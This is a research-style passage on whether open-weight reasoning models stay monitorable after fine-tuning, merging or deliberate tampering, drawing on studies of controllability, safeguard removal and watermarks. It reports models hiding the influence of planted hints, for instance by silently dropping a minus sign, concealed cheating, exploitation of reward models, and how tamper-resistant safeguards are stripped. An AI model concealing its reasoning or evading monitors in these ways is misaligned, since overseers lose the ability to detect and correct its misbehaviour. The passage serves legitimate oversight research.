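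To tell whether the reasoning has lost information or the monitor is merely outdated, the experimenters would use three monitors: the original, a more capable model with a new prompt, and one that sees only the final output. The first two should also read chains of thought matched for length, with copied answers removed.

If fine-tuning makes one version cheat less, its remaining cheating may be easier or harder to catch, which could distort the comparison. The experimenters should therefore compare detection on prompts where both versions misbehave, and report how often each version misbehaves overall. Some versions may misbehave too rarely to give a detection rate. The customer-service model that Anwar and colleagues trained without the chi-squared constraint stopped lying altogether in their test.

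To test a wider range of behaviours, the experimenters could use the datasets and scoring code released with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Some of the tests insert a hint into the prompt and compare 30 samples from the model with the hint to 30 without it. If the model has a 20% chance of giving the hinted answer in either case, the two measured rates will often differ by 10 percentage points, and the monitor is then penalised for missing an influence that didn't exist. The researchers encountered this problem when one of their tests showed an apparent loss of monitorability late in a training run. To fix it, they use 60% of the samples to select questions on which the hint has a clear effect and the rest to score the monitor, and they withhold the result if too few questions qualify. Fine-tuning could easily change how much a model responds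 to hints, so a test of whether monitorability survives it would need the same precaution.

The results could also help explain why RECAP's signal faded. If signals decay when a model doesn't use them, the coding model's gain should last longer than the DeepSeek model's, because only the coding model's reasoning came to have more influence on its output. After fine-tuning, the experimenters would cut the reasoning short again to test whether that influence had lasted, and would also check whether the monitor's detection rate had held up.

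## What ordinary fine-tuning does to written reasoning in open models

Most open reasoning models have never had monitorability training. Their reasoning is worth reading partly because they are bad at controlling it. A model told to reason without using a certain word usually uses it anyway, sometimes right after writing that it shouldn't. A model that can't keep a harmless word out of its reasoning probably can't keep out a plan to cheat either. In April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an experiment on how little fine-tuning it takes to give models more control over their reasoning.

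### What 240 examples did to controllability

The experiment used CoT-Control, a test that OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had introduced a month earlier. Each task pairs a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. A model's controllability is the share of its responses in which the reasoning follows the instruction. The 13 models OpenAI tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%.

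Nishimura-Gasparian at METR trained LoRAs on four open models (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) to follow instructions about their reasoning, then tested them on 900 CoT-Control tasks. The training instructions came from a different collection. After 240 training examples, average controllability rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, with larger gains for the GPT-OSS models than for the Qwen models. The models improved most at writing in a given letter case, avoiding certain words and inserting given sentences. In one task, GPT-OSS-120B had to write "This reasoning is not suspicious" at the start and end of its reasoning. Before fine-tuning it left out the closing sentence, and afterwards it included both.

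The two collections share one nearly identical instruction, to use only capital letters. Leaving it out lowers the average gain from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points, so most of the improvement carried over to instructions the models hadn't practised. However, those instructions are still similar in style to the practised ones, and following them is very different from hiding a plan.

So few examples probably can't teach a new skill. Nishimura-Gasparian thinks the models already had the ability and fine-tuning brought it out. If so, training for some other purpose might bring it out too. OpenAI's own models went from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and the company seemed unsure why.

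METR cautions that leading developers are unlikely to train for controllability directly, but this is less reassuring for open models, which other companies can fine-tune. A French company may want the model to reason in French so that its staff can read the reasoning, and a company with a tight budget may want the reasoning kept under a word limit. Both would be training the model to follow instructions about its reasoning, and METR's training data included both types of instruction.

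METR's other main caveat is that its experiment has not shown that monitorability fell. Compliance of 8.8% is still low, and the experiment did not include a monitor. A model that can leave things out of its reasoning also needs an incentive to do so, which the hospital's discharge notes wouldn't provide. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models, using six of the monitoring tests by Guan and colleagues. The correlation depended on the choice of instruction and monitoring test, so nobody can use a six-point rise in controllability to predict how far detection would fall.

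### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, from February 2026, also started with finished open models and found that further training often made their reasoning more monitorable. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and the right format.

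To measure monitorability, they mainly planted hints in prompts and had a second model judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score, from 0 to 1, is the one Guan and colleagues use. The researchers excluded tests in which the hints changed fewer than 5% of the answers. This table gives the gains, averaged over both models and several subjects:

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
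|---|---|---|
| Maths, code, science and instruction following | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| The same without instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column somewhat overstates the gains because it uses the best result from the first 300 steps. A score that only fluctuated by 0.03 around a constant value would still show a gain of about 0.03. Such fluctuation could account for half of the science figure but not for most of the others.

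Training on instruction following also helped as a separate last stage. The researchers trained both models on the other three subjects for 600 steps, then on instruction following alone for another 600. The best score was 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 in the runs without instruction following. The two-stage runs were 50% longer, so some of the difference may come from the extra training. Even so, in this case a later round of training left the reasoning more monitorable.

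Some training failed to improve monitorability or reduced it. When Qwen3-4B trained only on science, its monitorability fell slightly on science questions and much more on code and on a test of deliberate underperformance. The smaller model's average score was 0.39 after training on easy maths problems but 0.21 after training on hard ones, which it had solved at most half the time. Coin flips would score 0.25. Allowing longer responses during training also lowered the average score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192, although the model became slightly better at the tasks.

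These scores may also overstate how monitorable the models are. As monitorability rose, the models attended more to the prompt and tended to attend less to their reasoning when producing the final answer. Since the hints were in the prompt, a model could get better at mentioning them without relying more on its written reasoning. The researchers therefore warn of a "false sense of monitorability." They also changed the conclusion of a piece of reasoning to see whether the answer changed with it. The results agreed well with the main score for Qwen3-4B but less consistently for the smaller model.

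The instruction-following result is the most interesting one to compare with METR's experiment. Here, models' reasoning became easier to monitor after they learned to follow instructions about their answers, whereas METR taught models to follow instructions about their reasoning and found that they became better at controlling it. Monitorability and control over reasoning may well increase together, but neither experiment measured both.

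Users don't always have checkable answers to reward, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that rewards that don't match what the trainer wants can reduce monitorability. Rewards for brevity have given mixed results. They made reasoning less complete in the compression experiment by Anwar and colleagues, but in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, models trained to reason briefly disclosed outside influences on their answers about as often as before. However, their reasoning became less useful for predicting their answers to related questions.

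### Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning

The hospital trains the model to imitate finished summaries rather than using reinforcement learning. These summaries contain no reasoning, and neither, probably, do most datasets that people use to customise open models. If the model normally reasons first, each training example also teaches it to answer without reasoning.

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured what this does to four open reasoning models of seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one with LoRA on chemistry questions and answers, and checked every 100 steps whether it still wrote complete reasoning before answering. The table shows how often each model did so at the end of training, when the training data was in that model's default format.

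| Model | Chemistry | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 60% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 0% | 58% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | About 100% |
| OLMo-3-7B | About 60% | 45% |

Three of the models stopped reasoning altogether on the subject they were fine-tuned on, which is the subject the hospital would use its model for. Two of them also reasoned much less on maths, which wasn't in the fine-tuning data. OLMo-3 still started to reason but often failed to finish properly.

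Someone who looked only at the answers could easily miss the loss of reasoning. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron got better at chemistry as their reasoning disappeared, and ended with 50% to 57% of answers correct. On maths, Qwen3-8B still got 80% right overall and 98% when it reasoned, which implies that it got only about half right when it didn't.

Suppose a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 80% of bad answers that come with reasoning and never flags an answer without it. If only 60% of bad answers come with reasoning, it catches 48% of all bad answers, and if none do, it catches nothing. The hospital would again see fewer flags. At least this failure is easy to find, since the hospital can count answers without reasoning even if it has no labelled examples and doesn't know what the monitor looks for.

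A model that leaves its written reasoning blank may still explain itself in its answer. The chemistry answers in the training data began with an explanation, so the models still had examples of explaining themselves there. A monitor could read those explanations if it were set to check the answers. The hospital's summaries contain no explanations, so its model would have no such examples.

Whether a model still reasons after fine-tuning depends a lot on how the training data represents missing reasoning, which many users never think about. The data can include an empty reasoning block or leave the block out, and the developer's default isn't always the safe choice. Llama-R1 leaves the block out by default, but when trained with an empty block it still reasoned on 71% of chemistry questions and all of the maths questions. Qwen3-8B's default is an empty block, but it did better on maths with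 the block left out.

Twist and colleagues also tried inserting an empty block and excluding it from the loss, so that training never rewarded the model for leaving it empty. This preserved much of the chemistry reasoning in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron, which had lost all of it in both plain formats. The exclusion itself may not have helped the other two models. Llama-R1 reasoned on 62% of chemistry questions with the exclusion and 71% with an ordinary empty block, while OLMo-3 reasoned on 69% and 80% of maths problems respectively. Adding reasoning written by GPT-5-mini preserved nearly all of Llama-R1's reasoning but left OLMo-3 with complete reasoning on only 22% of maths problems.

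These figures measure whether reasoning is present, not whether it is monitorable. Encouragingly, a small audit by Twist and colleagues found that the surviving reasoning was about as correct as before, but correct reasoning can still omit what a monitor needs. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a reasoning model on ordinary answers without reasoning and then tested whether a monitor can still catch misbehaviour from the remaining reasoning. This gap is surprising because such fine-tuning must be common.

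### OLMo-3 after each stage of its developer's training

The experiments so far all trained a finished model further, as a user would. Developers use many of the same methods to produce the finished model, so their results offer some indirect evidence of the methods' effects. OLMo-3 is convenient for studying these effects because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model as it stood after each training stage.

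Dhoot tested four of these versions. The first had only learned to predict text. The second had also imitated example responses (supervised fine-tuning), the third had then learned to favour the better of two responses (preference tuning), and the fourth had gone through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Dhoot chose 100 exam questions that the first version could often answer, planted a wrong answer in data attached to each question, and sampled 20 responses per question from each version. Dhoot then used a language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned using the planted answer.

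| Version | Gave the planted answer | Hid its influence, when it gave that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | About 10% | Most often |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Nearly 20%, the highest | 43%, the lowest |
| After preference tuning | Slightly less often | Over 50% |
| After reinforcement learning | Least often | About as often as after preference tuning |

The pretrained model's concealment is mostly an artefact. In 85% of the cases counted as concealment, the model rambled, often repeating the question, and never engaged with the planted answer.

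After supervised fine-tuning, the model was most easily misled and also most open about it. Often it worked out the right answer, noted that the attached data disagreed, and switched to the planted answer. After preference tuning, it no longer voiced this doubt. It would drop a minus sign or change a constant without saying so until its calculation reached the planted answer, or reinterpret the question to make that answer correct. This is much harder for a monitor to catch, because a dropped minus sign looks like an honest mistake.

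Reinforcement learning then made the model less likely to follow hints toward a planted answer, but no more open about following them. When it did give the planted answer, it tended to justify it by citing something else in the attached data, such as the stated success rate. A user who saw only that the model followed fewer hints might conclude that its reasoning had become more trustworthy.

A smaller run on a second set of questions showed a similar pattern. But the evidence covers only one family of models and one type of hint, and the training stages differed in data as well as method, so the results can't show that preference tuning itself causes concealment. They do suggest that anyone who applies preference tuning to an open model should test the monitor again afterward, even if supervised fine-tuning did no harm.

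### Does post-training change how much the answer depends on the reasoning?

Admitting to a hint is different from depending on the written steps. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) measured dependence with a puzzle in which every step has one correct result. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model tracks them through a series of swaps, writing down the contents after each one. Xin then changed one of the written steps and let the model continue.

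For example, if the boxes start as A B C D, swapping the first two gives B A C D. Xin might change that line to A C B D. If the next instruction is to swap the last two boxes, a model that relies on its written steps will write A C D B, while one that has tracked the boxes internally will write the correct answer, B A D C.

The next table compares Alibaba's Qwen3 models before and after all of the company's post-training. It gives the share of altered solutions in which the model followed the change, counting only puzzles where its own steps had been correct up to that point.

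| Parameters | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 58% | 86% |
| 4 billion | 93% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 93% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 97% | 100% |

In models with 4 billion or more parameters, post-training changed reliance on the written steps by less than three percentage points. The large gap at 1.7 billion probably reflects a difference in ability, because the base model got its own steps right 53% of the time, compared with 93% for the post-trained model. Across all 25 models, reliance on the steps very closely tracked the ability to do them correctly.

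This result is reassuring, but only for a narrow range of tasks. With four or more swaps, none of the capable models did better than guessing unless it wrote out the steps, so there was no chance for post-training to make the steps unnecessary. A model can presumably write a discharge summary without reasoning first, and Xin's experiment provides little evidence about whether its reasoning would matter for that task. Xin also tested the post-trained models with their usual reasoning mode switched off and gave them worked examples to copy, which differs from how people normally use them.

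Training seems to matter more for whether models admit to influences. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared twelve open reasoning models and found that training method and model family predicted better than size how often a model acknowledged hints.

### How developers of open models shape reasoning

Developers usually train a model's reasoning directly before they release the model. DeepSeek began R1's post-training with examples of reasoning selected for readability. It then rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, and later filtered out reasoning with long paragraphs or blocks of code. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless, it used a reward model that scored the reasoning as well as the answer.

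Alibaba removed examples from Qwen3's initial training data whose reasoning showed guesswork or contradicted the answer. MiniMax trained M1's reasoning so heavily against a reward model that M1 learned to exploit the reward model's bias toward length. Moonshot penalised length in Kimi K2 until its reasoning was at most a paragraph long. Several developers, including Alibaba and Nvidia, trained their models on human preferences after the reasoning stage but did not say clearly whether the reward model's input included the reasoning.

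Some of this could help a monitor. Reasoning in one language is easier to read, and models benefit from examples in which the reasoning matches the answer. But filtering out guesswork might teach a model not to mention that it is guessing, and the hospital's monitor for invented facts would look for such admissions. Rewarding harmless-looking reasoning could also make it less honest, as Korbak and colleagues warned. Nobody seems to have measured how any of these choices affected the finished models, so it is hard to say what a user's fine-tuning would preserve.

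OpenAI has committed to not putting direct pressure on its leading models' reasoning, but it found that it had done so by accident when reinforcement learning graders saw reasoning they weren't meant to see. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepted the evidence, and the reviewer judged that it removed about 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

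This makes it less likely that showing reasoning to a grader always ruins it. The deliberate training at DeepSeek or MiniMax may still have done harm, because those companies intended the reward to change the reasoning, and they trained different models for different purposes. The investigation was possible only because OpenAI had records of its own training. A hospital that fine-tunes R1 can't rerun DeepSeek's harmlessness training with the reasoning hidden from the grader to see what would have changed.

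### Changes between generations of models

A user can also lose monitorability by replacing the model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how developers' choices affect two proxies for monitorability, namely controllability and how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models can both increase controllability. Better pretraining and some architecture changes let models do more without written reasoning. The researchers call both proxies imperfect but expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

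The finding on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with OpenAI's report from March, in which controllability fell more than tenfold as a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model trained on maths. This may be because the March run used only maths, while developers usually train on a much wider mix of tasks that includes following instructions. Users can't count on reinforcement learning either to raise controllability or to lower it.

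The finding on generated data may matter more to users, since many of them train on answers from a stronger model, which are cheaper than answers written by people. If such data makes reasoning more controllable even when no example mentions the reasoning, METR's worry about accidental pressure applies to a very common practice. But OpenAI was studying its own training, and a short LoRA run on generated answers might have little effect.

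Users can't control the effect of pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models built on better text predictors can do more without writing out their reasoning. In Xin's puzzle, the capable models had to write out their steps once there were four swaps. A model with a stronger base might manage eight without doing so, and any steps it did write on those puzzles would not have to be the ones that produced the answer. A hospital that repeats the same fine-tuning on each new release could therefore still end up with written reasoning that reveals less.

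## Deliberate removal: what tamper-resistance research shows

The hospital would lose its monitorability by accident, but someone else who downloads the same model may want to remove it, and further training can make a model reveal less to monitors. Nobody appears to have built monitorability to withstand deliberate removal and tested whether it does. The closest evidence comes from research on misuse safeguards and on watermarks that let other people recognise a model's text, both of which developers also train into open weights.

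### Safeguards against misuse

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that malicious fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets could also weaken them, though to a lesser extent, even when the user didn't intend it.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build a stronger safeguard. Their method, TAR, first scrambles the model's internal representations of texts on dangerous biology until the model does no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the subject. It then simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard still holds afterward. The original paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on 28 test attacks, while the published abstract claims resistance to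 "hundreds of steps".

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of those attacks on the released model, five times each with different random seeds and 1,000 steps per run. The originally reported scores fell within the range of the reruns. But for all three attacks, the best of the five runs brought the model above 60% on the biology questions, close to its score before TAR and well above the 25% expected from guessing.

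An attacker needs only one successful run. If an attack succeeds one time in three, five independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − (2/3)⁵). The original paper's main result obscured this because it was a mean over the 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on a single approach, so the two that broke the safeguard had little effect on it. Claims that a monitor survived fine-tuning call for the same caution, since one good run may be luck.

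A second defence, RepNoise, had kept a model refusing more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues reran the test, at two of the learning rates they tried, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as an undefended one. Training on 100 harmless examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour. TAR's model regained much of its biology score after training on text that didn't cover the dangerous material. That text couldn't have taught the model the dangerous material, so the model must still have had the knowledge.

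TAR also damaged the model. The model's score on school maths problems fell from 74% to 5%, and it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

### Longer attacks in 2026

Researchers have developed many more defences since then, but the results haven't improved much. In *TamperBench*, Hossain (2026) tested 21 open models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences of this type largely fail.

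In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences against an attacker who keeps training. They applied each defence to four open models of seven or eight billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on harmful examples for 3,375 steps at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

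The "72 out of 72" result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because any increase counts and the smallest was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but that model was much less capable to begin with, averaging 43% on general benchmarks compared with 66% for the undefended version. Zloczower and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and they can't say whether VAA would withstand a longer attack.

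Their explanation also applies to monitorability. Each defence prepares the model for a limited attacker, such as one who takes a few training steps or changes the weights only slightly. The developer has to set those limits before release, but the attacker can then train for as long as they like. As with RECAP's heads, nothing keeps the protection in place once the weights are public.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

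The safeguard that has lasted longest is filtering the training data before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to dangerous biology and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. The models still resisted relearning the subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times what earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had withstood.

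They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which is closer to the hospital's case. The filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology didn't change. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working.

Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information given in the prompt, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't very much. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect data to be the main obstacle for attackers. The dataset they used and its test questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and the dataset contains only a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous material.

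### Watermarks in open weights

A text watermark is a statistical pattern, invisible to readers, that a detector can find. In one common scheme, a secret key marks a quarter of the vocabulary as "green" at each position, and the software that picks the next token favours green ones. An ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. A text with 80 is nearly five standard deviations above that, so it almost certainly carries the watermark.

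The user of an open model controls the software that picks the words and can leave this step out. Developers therefore train the model to imitate its own watermarked output, so that the weights make green words more likely. The watermark then resembles instilled monitorability, because a developer trained it in for someone else to read and the model works just as well without it.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, trained this watermark into Llama-2-7B and then made the kinds of changes users make. A detector set to wrongly flag 5% of unwatermarked texts found 99% of the watermarked model's texts before any changes and at least 98% after 4-bit quantization. Fine-tuning did far more damage, as it did to Duan's probes.

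| Fine-tuning | Detected after 500 steps | Detected after 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on maths | 99% | 99% |
| All weights on maths | 75% | 55% |
| LoRA on web text | 76% | 52% |
| All weights on web text | 35% | 22% |

Nobody in these runs was trying to remove the watermark. The maths rows look better partly because the detector was run on continuations of news articles. On maths text, the watermark of the maths-trained models faded much more. Similarly, reasoning models trained on chemistry answers lost most of their written reasoning on chemistry. A hospital that tested its monitor only on general text might therefore miss damage on discharge notes, which are what it needs to monitor.

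Watermarks last longer if the developer spends more training on them. Gloaguen and colleagues compared a watermark trained into a small GPT-2 model on 40 million tokens with one trained on about 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths, a stricter detector, with a 1% false-alarm rate, found 48% of texts with the 40-million-token watermark and 81% with the 9-billion-token one. When they trained the model from scratch to write watermarked text, the detector found 91%. After fine-tuning on web text, it found 47%, 63% and 57% respectively, so the extra training helped less.

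The watermark result gives some reason to expect Steerling's concept layer, which Guide Labs trained throughout pretraining, to survive fine-tuning better than RECAP's signal, which Dingeto added to a finished model. But the result comes from a very small model, and even the best version lost a lot on web text.

Whether a signal survives fine-tuning may also depend on its content. *Turning Your Strength into Watermark* (2023) describes a watermark that developers inject as knowledge instead of as a preference for certain words. It remained statistically detectable after LoRA fine-tuning on a dataset that didn't contain the watermarked texts. Fine-tuning may leave a fact mostly intact if the training data never involves it, whereas any sentence in that data can shift a preference among common words.

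### Training a watermark to survive merging

Users also merge open models, combining the weights of two models into one without further training. When Gloaguen and colleagues merged their watermarked model in equal parts with the original, detection fell to 50%. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) trained a watermark to withstand merging. At every training step, they blended the model with its unwatermarked original and adjusted the weights so that the blend would still carry the watermark.

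The table shows detection rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a 1% false-alarm rate. Each cell gives the rate for the standard watermark first and the merge-resistant one second. The last row is for an equal merge of the two fine-tuned models, using one of the three merging methods tested.

| Model | English text | German text | Maths text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 98.7% / 98.0% | 98.8% / 99.0% | 95.8% / 96.4% |
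| Fine-tuned on German | 35.4% / 33.8% | 14.0% / 17.1% | 25.0% / 28.5% |
| Fine-tuned on maths | 34.9% / 36.1% | 41.4% / 39.8% | 21.4% / 24.4% |
| Both fine-tuned models merged | 34.8% / 47.0% | 21.6% / 70.4% | 8.3% / 53.0% |

The training protected the watermark against merging but did almost nothing against fine-tuning, which still removed most of it. So a developer can train for durability, but perhaps only against the changes included in training.

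Merging even strengthened the new watermark. On German text, the detector found it in 70% of the merged model's output, but in only 40% of the output of the better of the two source models. A likely reason is that an equal merge halves whatever each round of fine-tuning added, and this watermark had been trained to survive dilution. A similar merge might help a monitor. In the CLIP study, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights roughly halved the old autoencoder's error, so a hospital could try blending its model with the original, though it would probably lose some of the improvement in its summaries.

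### How far these comparisons apply to monitorability

Data filtering has the best record of resisting tampering, but it is the least applicable to monitorability. It keeps certain data out of training, so an attacker has to find and pay for that data. Monitorability is a property the model has to keep, and an attacker doesn't need special data to remove it, since RECAP's added readability faded under ordinary training.

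O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents, but fails for propensities such as toxicity, which don't depend on particular facts. In models from another team, filtering out toxic and otherwise harmful text didn't consistently make fine-tuning attacks harder. A habit of writing out informative reasoning looks more like a propensity than precise knowledge.

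The failures of TAR and RepNoise are more encouraging, at least for probes. In both cases developers tried to erase information from a model, and much of it survived. An owner who wants to hide harmfulness from every possible probe faces the same difficulty. When Fel and colleagues trained models not to rely on a concept, refitted linear probes could usually still detect it. But the owner only has to defeat the probe in use, and a frozen probe is the easiest to defeat, as the models trained against one showed. Written reasoning is even more vulnerable, because the model can do many tasks without it.

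Watermarks are the closest match, partly because their loss is also hard to notice, since text that has lost its watermark looks like text that never had one. The main difference is that a watermark is an arbitrary preference among words, while a monitor for harmfulness may read something the model needs. So the watermark results are probably a better guide to signals like RECAP's, which the model barely used, than to probes that read what the model already represents.

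Some defences that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed are designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Monitorability might have similar protection without special training, wherever the model can do the task only through the readable part. In the longer versions of Xin's box puzzle, for example, an owner who suppressed the written steps would lose the answers too. A concept layer with no residual would have some of this protection, though the owner could still shift the work from named to unlabelled concepts. The protection lasts only until someone trains the model to do the task without the readable part.

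### Who needs the monitor to work

An owner who runs a model privately can avoid monitoring without changing the model, because the monitor is a separate program that the owner can switch off. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that controls on inputs and outputs can't restrict someone who has direct access to the model. Even monitorability that could never be removed would make no difference here, because nobody would be monitoring the model.

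Resistance to removal matters only if a second party inspects the model, such as a cloud company that hosts it, a customer who buys access to it, an auditor or a regulator. A host has the weights on its own machines and could run a probe, while a customer usually receives only text, possibly without the reasoning.

Unlike the original developer, a second party can also refuse to run a modified model. If a host tests its monitor on labelled cases from the model and finds that the monitor no longer works, it can decline to run the model, whether the owner removed the signal on purpose or lost it by accident. The host could also ask for a repair, since Anwar and colleagues used further training to make concealed cheating easier to detect. This approach can work even if monitorability is easy to remove, as long as its removal is easy to notice.

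This moves the difficulty to the test. An owner who knows the test cases could prepare the model for them, so the second party has to keep some private. It also has to confirm that the model it tested is the one in use. Both problems seem easier to solve than building a signal that no amount of training can erase.

### Is it worth making removal harder?

Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay malicious fine-tuning and that nobody should treat them as durable protection yet. Qi and colleagues also conclude that the defences they tested don't stop a determined attacker, but they say such methods may make attacks require more effort. They compare rating these defences to rating a safe. One standard certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know even though the safe will eventually open.

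For dangerous knowledge, the comparison to safes slightly overstates the protection. A burglar has to open every safe separately, but one person who strips the safeguards from an open model can upload the result for everyone. Even safeguards that take a lot of work to remove may therefore not protect much. Monitorability is less vulnerable to this problem where second parties test models, because a host can reject a stripped copy no matter who made it or how much work it took.

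Making safeguards harder to remove most clearly helps owners who might remove them by accident. Qi and colleagues distinguish this safety problem, which affects average users, from the security problem of stopping every attacker, and they say that progress on safety is worthwhile even without security. The hospital is one of these average users. But developers can't assume that a method designed to stop attackers will protect it, since RepNoise failed after training on 100 harmless examples and circuit breaking failed after training on Wikipedia.

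A more promising idea is to copy the approach behind the merge-resistant watermark and simulate a typical user's fine-tuning while training for monitorability. Nobody seems to have tried this. TAR's record suggests that it wouldn't stop an attacker, who can always fine-tune beyond what the developer simulated. But the hospital has no reason to do that, and will stop fine-tuning when its summaries are good enough.

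It is safer to assume that determined attackers will succeed and to test what they could do with the model, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

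## Who tests a modified model: release policies and law

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, to find out how dangerous an attacker with good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars could make it. OpenAI measured what the altered model could do but didn't report whether a monitor would still work on it, which a hospital using a modified model would need to know.

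### What OpenAI tested, and what it left to others

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how researchers modified gpt-oss to test its risks before release. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% while general ability held up. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the biology version beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. The hacking version's gains on professional-level exercises were small enough to be noise, and no model could complete a simulated network attack unaided. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

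The study reasonably left monitorability out of its test of worst-case misuse, because an attacker running the model privately can switch the monitor off. But this means the study provides no information about how well monitors work for ordinary users.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI put no direct pressure on either model's chain of thought during training, because such pressure can teach a model to hide misbehaviour. OpenAI hoped this would let developers build their own monitors. It also warned them that they might need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products, and that they should filter or summarise the reasoning before showing it to users. The card reports no test of monitorability before or after fine-tuning. OpenAI had access to altered models, but it did not publish its monitorability tests for others to use until 2026.

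Outside researchers have since supplied some of the missing evidence. Gpt-oss-120b was among the models in two experiments: METR's, which used 240 examples to make reasoning more controllable, and Anwar and colleagues', which made reasoning less informative by shortening it. A user can also reduce the amount of reasoning a monitor can read, without any training, by setting the model's reasoning effort to "low".

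### What Thinking Machines tested

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, on July 15, 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), anyone could download the full weights at launch or fine-tune the model on Tinker, the company's hosted service. The company held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, for further testing and released them on July 30.

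Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes widening access in stages, and only as the evidence supports it. The early stages could include monitored access over the internet, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. Inkling's weights were public from the first day, so this policy will matter more for stronger models.

According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Thinking Machines ran its own tests on Inkling, gave four outside organisations early access, and did a fine-tuning study meant to bring out worst-case capabilities. It also used versions with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model could do in biology, chemistry and hacking without safeguards. It concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. One of the outside testers, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage, which are closer to what a monitor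 is meant to catch, but it tested Inkling itself before release rather than a modified version. Neither this model card nor Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) mentions monitorability.

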